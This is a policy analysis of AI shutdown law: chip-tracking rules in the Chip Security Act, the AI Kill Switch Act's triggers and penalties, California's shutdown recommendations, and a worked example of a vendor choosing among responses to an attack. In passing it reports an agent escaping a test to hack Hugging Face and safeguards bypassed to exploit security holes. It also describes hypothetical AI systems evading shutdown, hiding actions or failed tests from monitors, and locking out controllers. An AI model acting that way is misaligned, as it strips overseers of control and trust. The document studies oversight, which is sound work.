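The industry also objects to the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

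Foster is an interested party, but one of Nvidia's own products makes his account easier to believe. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Smuggled chips are harder to track because a smuggler would have no reason to run the tool.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

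The bill would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they aren't allowed. It would not require remote shutdown, though the first version came closer to requiring it than supporters now suggest.

The US House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It also directed the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to include a kill switch or a deliberate slowdown. That was a fair reading, so Nvidia had some reason to worry in August 2025.

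A House committee later approved a milder version of the bill. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding similar text to the annual defense bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require for exported chips | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
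| Accepted methods | Any feasible location technique | Inspections, written confirmations from a trusted company, timed signals to a server, or others |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of changing how smuggled chips work | Required | No longer listed |
| Kill switch or geofence | Not mentioned | Nothing directs Commerce to require one |

A chip could therefore satisfy the June text without measuring its location, if an inspector came and counted it. Rehman (2026), a critic who wants a stricter law, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version provided only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

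The bill states only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that it "explicitly forbids" them. The June text also lets the department demand "enhanced" mechanisms some years later, and leaves unclear whether it could choose a kill switch on its own initiative.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8, takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*)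 describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips and mention no shutdown function. They reported that the House could vote that week, so the measure was not yet law. Its prospects are good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Under the June text, a failed check could lead to a report to the Commerce Department, but the chip would keep running. An honest owner's chip would therefore not shut down if it failed a check by mistake. However, a smuggled chip in a shielded room could also fail every check and keep working unless someone found it.

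## Shutdown requirements for AI models

Customers of an AI service use the model through an account and don't possess the hardware, as a chip smuggler does. The vendor can therefore cut off a customer by refusing the next request, and can restore service just as quickly.

### What there is to switch off

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps) or a whole company account. The model's vendor has similar options, and can also withdraw one version of the model or close the service.

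| What the vendor stops | Kind of disabling | Who loses the service |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Per-unit | One person or company, or whoever has stolen the login |
| One customer's deployment | Per-unit | Everyone who uses that customer's product, perhaps every ward in a hospital chain |
| One model version | Fleet-wide | Every customer who relies on that version |
| All service | Fleet-wide | Every customer of the vendor |

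An agent can't take its next step without the model, but the effects of its earlier steps remain. If it has installed malware on somebody else's server, the malware keeps running. MuleSoft's product therefore also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task.

A developer can't shut down a downloaded copy of its model by cutting off access. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without sending requests to the publisher. The publisher can take the file off its website but can't recall the copies, and a vendor has the same problem if someone steals its weights. Stopping those copies would require control over the chips they run on.

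A vendor can use only the levels of shutdown it has prepared. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit security holes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

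### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would set up a procedure for shutting down AI models and put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have built the model, so a cloud provider that sells access to another company's model could qualify. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt,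 and those that only publish weights appear to fall outside the definition. DHS would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how companies release their weights, so it might broaden them.

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
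- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky;
- shut the system down.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says developers would also have to be able to throttle, or slow down, a system, but the bill only directs DHS to consider requiring this. DHS would likewise only have to consider requiring developers to be able to restrict a single capability and to move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. It is odd that the bill makes these milder measures optional, since they would often do the least harm.

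DHS could order a company to act once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
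- the system gets out of control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If DHS issued an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

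A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to resist. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the $20 million fine is about a seventh of a day's revenue. Minor violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days.

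The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives this right only to the company, so a hospital that had lost access to the model could not appeal.

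### Would the bill have covered its own examples?

The sponsors cite the June order to Anthropic and a July incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Neither would probably have triggered the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. DHS could argue that the exclusion no longer applied, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent on another company's servers has left that environment. A court might accept this, but it would be better to state it in the bill.

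The June case fits even less well. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but according to published accounts nobody had died, there was no large damage, and neither model had acted on its own, so DHS probably could not have issued the Commerce Department's order. The bill might still have helped, because it would have required Anthropic to have tools for suspending particular users, though not to know their nationality.

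In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

### California's order and what came of it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend whether developers of the most advanced "frontier" models should have to build in an emergency shutoff that outsiders can test. The order also asked about independent audits and incident reports. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

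California Governor Newsom released AI safety recommendations on November 18. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies should have to develop plans for containing and shutting down their models and have those plans verified, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

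Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and that the state could use its power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. The agencies also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

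The demonstration improves on the federal bill, which requires a company to maintain the shutdown capability but not to prove in advance that it works. Under the bill, a company could believe it had complied until the first real order failed. Letting the company act first is also sensible, since it knows its customers and can often choose a smaller measure, but if a shutdown is necessary, any time the company spends arguing delays it.

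None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to enact "real shutdown authority", and legislators could introduce bills from December 7.

### Why supporters want a legal duty

The case for remote shutdown is stronger for AI models than for buses or power plants, where the operator can usually stop the machine and knows what depends on it. A trick that gets around a model's safeguards for one user will probably work for every user, because they all use the same model. The vendor can see the trick spreading across thousands of accounts, while each customer sees only its own. Agents also work quickly, so the harm could spread before the vendor reached its customers by phone. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than with most machines, because nobody has to visit the customers to restart anything.

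Vendors can already stop serving a model. To explain what a law would add, Lieu argues in an op-ed that in June the government had no option milder than a worldwide shutdown and had to improvise with an export rule. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly argues, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

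The campaign group ControlAI, which supports the bill, is more concerned about speed. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the group warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. Regulators have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once, so ControlAI wants governments to have kill switches too.

Under the bill, DHS would order a shutdown and the company's own staff would carry it out. This is slower than a government switch, but it means that an intruder at DHS could not stop a model directly. Someone might still forge an order, and employees who feared a fine of $20 million a day might obey it before checking. A company should therefore confirm every order through a second channel, even if that delays the shutdown by a few minutes.

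Opponents fear that the switch itself would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario that it likens to science fiction, in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers. The title's claim is hard to sustain against this bill, because vendors can already turn their models off and the bill doesn't require a new remote channel. But the scenario exposes a weakness in the supporters' case, since a stop command that runs on the same servers as the model may fail when the model is the problem. Mills suggests putting the control outside the model, by isolating its network or cutting off its hardware. The bill lets DHS decide where to put the control.

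### Frazier's three questions

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), an essay on the legal site Lawfare, describes it as dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what the shutdown turns off and when it is justified. The federal bill resolves some of these questions, though not always well.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. This would let one official take a model away from every customer by mistake, though supporters can fairly reply that an emergency leaves no time to get three signatures and that Congress and the courts would review the order afterward. If California gets its own power, its officials could perhaps mistakenly cut off a hospital in Ohio, unless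 the law limited the order to users in the state.

The order could turn off anything from one account to the whole system. The action has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that leaves out the harm the shutdown itself would do. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for emergency orders. Adding it would take one sentence. The bill also doesn't define "shut down". Vendors may sell the same model through other companies' clouds, so an order should state whether those copies have to stop too.

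The bill's rule on when the government can act is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A coding assistant that hid one failed test from a monitor might count as concealing an action, even if nobody was harmed. But a model helping a criminal prepare an attack would probably not count as an incident until people had died or the damage had reached $100 million, because it would be doing what its user asked. The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. A credible risk triggers only the milder measures that DHS must consider requiring, although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

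Other proposals rely on officials' judgment instead. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California for not defining an emergency. It makes the same complaint about "serious and immediate danger", the standard in the outline of a federal SAFE AI Act that three members of Congress released on November 19. A vague standard lets officials act before anyone dies, but it also lets them act on a weak suspicion, so somebody else should check their reasoning soon afterward.

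### Asking a court first

A law could also require a judge's approval before the government stops a model. For example, the government might have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Court approval first |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must establish | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophe is imminent |
| Who must be convinced before the model stops | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court |
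| Likelier error | A false stop that lasts until someone reverses it | A missed or late stop |

The court rule is stricter than the Kill Switch Act in most respects, but it would let the government act before the damage occurs, which the Act mostly would not. The court rule's weakness is that it requires a hearing, so if evidence of an attack arrives on a Friday night, the attack may be over before a judge has read it.

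A compromise would let DHS stop a model immediately on evidence of imminent harm, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then end even if nobody at DHS admitted the mistake. The government would have to justify the stop, instead of the company having to get it reversed.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe AI models. If the government blocks a release by mistake, the vendor loses sales and the public waits for the benefits, but no hospital suddenly loses a tool it relies on. Courts can therefore take longer over a model that nobody uses yet.

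### A hospital and an attacker on the same model

Suppose 300 hospitals use a vendor's newest model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. An attacker with 40 accounts has found a way around the model's safeguards and is using it to break into water utilities' computers. The vendor can suspend accounts, slow the service, move all users to an older model, or shut the model down.

Let *A* be the harm the attack does per hour if nobody interferes, and *H* the harm per hour to the hospitals and other honest users if they lose the model completely. If a measure stops a share *e* of the attack and costs honest users a share *d* of the benefit, the harm left per hour is

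(1 − *e*) × *A* + *d* × *H*.

The shares in the table are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Measure | Share of the attack stopped | Share of the benefit lost | Harm left per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the accounts the vendor has identified | 70% | Almost none | 0.3*A* |
| Slow every account to a fifth of its speed | 80% | 60% | 0.2*A* + 0.6*H* |
| Move everyone to an older model | 90% | 20% | 0.1*A* + 0.2*H* |
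| Shut the model down | 100% | 100% | *H* |

With these numbers, suspending accounts is best if the attack does less harm than a full shutdown would. Using the older model is best if the attack does between one and eight times as much harm as a shutdown, and a full shutdown is best above that. Slowing everyone down is never best, because using the older model results in less of both kinds of harm.

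Suspension works only on accounts the vendor has found, and the attacker can open new ones. If one of the 40 accounts belongs to a hospital and the attacker is using it with a stolen password, suspending it also cuts off the hospital. Blocking a pattern of use, such as requests to find security holes, would catch accounts the vendor has missed, but it would also stop the water utilities' security staff from using the model to find those holes first.

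Throttling is more useful if the vendor caps each account instead of slowing everyone. Suppose a hospital sends 300 requests an hour, while the attacker sends 200,000 from 40 accounts, or 5,000 from each. A cap of 1,000 requests an hour per account cuts the attack to a fifth and doesn't affect the hospital. The attacker would need another 160 accounts to return to its original rate, so the cap works best if the vendor checks who is opening accounts.

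Switching to an older model helps only if that model is worse at breaking into computers but still good enough at checking prescriptions. The vendor also has to keep it ready to run, and hospitals have to test their software with it beforehand, since it may miss drug combinations that the new one catches. In June, Anthropic's customers could presumably switch to its earlier models, because the order covered only the two newest. That would have been much less harmful than losing all service.

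A full shutdown also may not stop an attacker who can switch to another model. If a downloaded model would let the attacker keep up a tenth of the attack, the shutdown prevents no more harm than the fallback does, and the hospitals still lose all use of the model that was shut down. The hospitals could switch to another vendor, but they would have to test the replacement on real prescriptions first, while an attacker can tolerate a few errors and switch sooner.

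Mills mentions data corruption as another risk of an abrupt cutoff. An agent that loses access to the model halfway through updating patients' records may leave some of them with the old dose and some with the new. The vendor could let hospitals' agents finish their current task while refusing the attacker's next request, much as a machine can brake under power before its motor switches off.

Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS probably could not order any of these measures at the start of the attack, because the model is following its user's instructions and the damage is still below the threshold. The vendor would have to act on its own. Once the damage passed the threshold, DHS could order a full shutdown, and the hospitals would learn of it only after the order went out.

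The vendor could do better with a fifth option, which is to verify the 300 hospitals in advance. It could then turn the model off for everyone else, much as SpaceX now serves only registered Starlink terminals in Ukraine. An attacker with a hospital's stolen password would still have access, but the vendor would have only 300 customers to check.
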